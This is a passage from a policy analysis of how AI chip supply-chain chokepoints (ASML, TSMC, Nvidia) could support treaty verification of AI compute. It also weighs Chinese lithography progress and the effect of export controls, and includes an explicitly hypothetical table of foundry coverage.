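A government could buy shares in a company and use the votes to press for verification. The United States took about 10% of Intel in August 2025, and a Taiwanese state fund has long held about 6% of TSMC. Neither holding is known to have led to a verification function. The American government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

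Urenco, the uranium enrichment company, is a better test because the British and Dutch states owned large parts of it. Their authority over the company helped them bring it into a common inspection system in 1983. But they had argued for years over inspectors' access, partly because they were as keen as Urenco's managers to protect its technology.

Owning shares in a chip company could make a government less willing to regulate it. Washington already has a similar conflict of interest with the H200, since it collects a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing would also have even less reason to believe reports from a chip company that the American government partly owned.

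Licences have the best record of the four. Their main weakness is that a reluctant company can do the work slowly or badly. Governments could reduce this risk by paying outsiders to write and test the design.

### How long will the chokepoints last?

This assumes the world still needs these companies. Chinese companies are furthest from replacing ASML's EUV machines. Their prototype has made no chips, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's commercial machines use several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production, and it is only one part of the machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reaches a similar judgement.

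Chinese toolmakers are closer to catching up in DUV immersion machines. In June 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a state-backed company in Shanghai was making the machines a month later, and the first were due at SMIC and two other chipmakers this year.

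The forecast may still be right about scale. James gives a target of five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, China would need 18 years to make as many immersion machines as it bought from ASML in 2024. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expects only limited commercial use for now.

For now, the machines China already has matter more. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that the roughly 90 lithography machines China bought in 2024 could process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. If each wafer had room for 60 dies and only 20% of them worked, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers to meet its 2026 target of 1.6 million AI dies. The institute wants tighter controls, and its estimate is a theoretical maximum for machines that also make ordinary chips. Even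 so, low yields and the supply of high-bandwidth memory probably limit Huawei more than lithography does.

The institute still puts China's output at only 1 to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Most of the 800,000 AI processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used dies that TSMC made. SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process on its DUV machines, but estimates suggest the process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the dies work.

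Nvidia is easier to replace than ASML or TSMC, but the effect on verification depends on who replaces it. Google, AMD and Broadcom also depend on TSMC, so TSMC's records would cover their chips too. Huawei's new chips come from SMIC, and inspectors under a treaty without China would not see them.

#### Weaker companies, weaker treaties

Suppose a treaty that does not include China counts AI chips at the foundries, and a foundry that refuses to cooperate cannot be replaced soon. The table gives invented figures for each foundry's share of the world's new AI chips and the share that the treaty would cover.

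| | TSMC | Samsung and Intel | SMIC | Covered if TSMC cooperates | Covered if TSMC refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dominates | 90% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Samsung and Intel grow | 60% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 35% |
| SMIC grows | 60% | 5% | 35% | 65% | 5% |

If Samsung and Intel grow, TSMC has less power to block the treaty, and the treaty still covers the same share of new chips. Growth at SMIC also makes a refusal by TSMC less damaging, because the refusal would remove 60 percentage points of coverage instead of 90. But the treaty would then cover at most 65% of new chips. Members could cover the rest only by bringing in China, so some of TSMC's blocking power would pass to the Chinese government.

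Governments that want more leverage over TSMC without losing coverage should therefore help its competitors inside the treaty. Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility of deliberately spreading out the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make AI chips alone. That would preserve the chokepoints by agreement. But China has spent years trying to escape this kind of dependence and would probably want a great deal in return for accepting it.

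### Acting early and the risk of speeding up substitutes

Ansari argues that governments need to develop built-in checks before chipmaking spreads, because they can require such checks only while a few companies make the chips. The published estimate for on-chip metering is that work begun now would lead to widespread use between mid-2032 and late 2034. Langdao Silex's light source could be in mass production before then, by 2031. If work started five years later, governments might no longer be able to require the technology by the time it was ready. Factory counts and inspections are ready sooner, which is a reason to begin with them.

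Pressure on companies and their customers could also make the chokepoints disappear faster. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lenient ones let evasion continue. Chatham House argues that people will find a way round any single point of control, and that unpredictable American policy gives allies reason to build up their own computing infrastructure.

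It is hard to tell how much the controls have sped up China's progress in chipmaking. Beijing was already funding its own chip industry before 2022, and controls on TSMC cut Huawei off from a better supplier than SMIC. But the controls also gave SMIC a large customer that could not buy elsewhere, and so a reason to keep improving an expensive process.

A Chinese developer cut off from Nvidia's chips by an export ban has to use a substitute, while one that can buy them with a built-in check has less reason to switch, provided it trusts the check. The H20 summons suggests that Chinese developers would not trust an American check. Governments that want to act early would do better to start joint work on an open design now, even though it will take longer than an American mandate. The measures heading for this year's defence bill would instead combine a ban on selling China the best chips with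 tracking rules that Washington writes alone.
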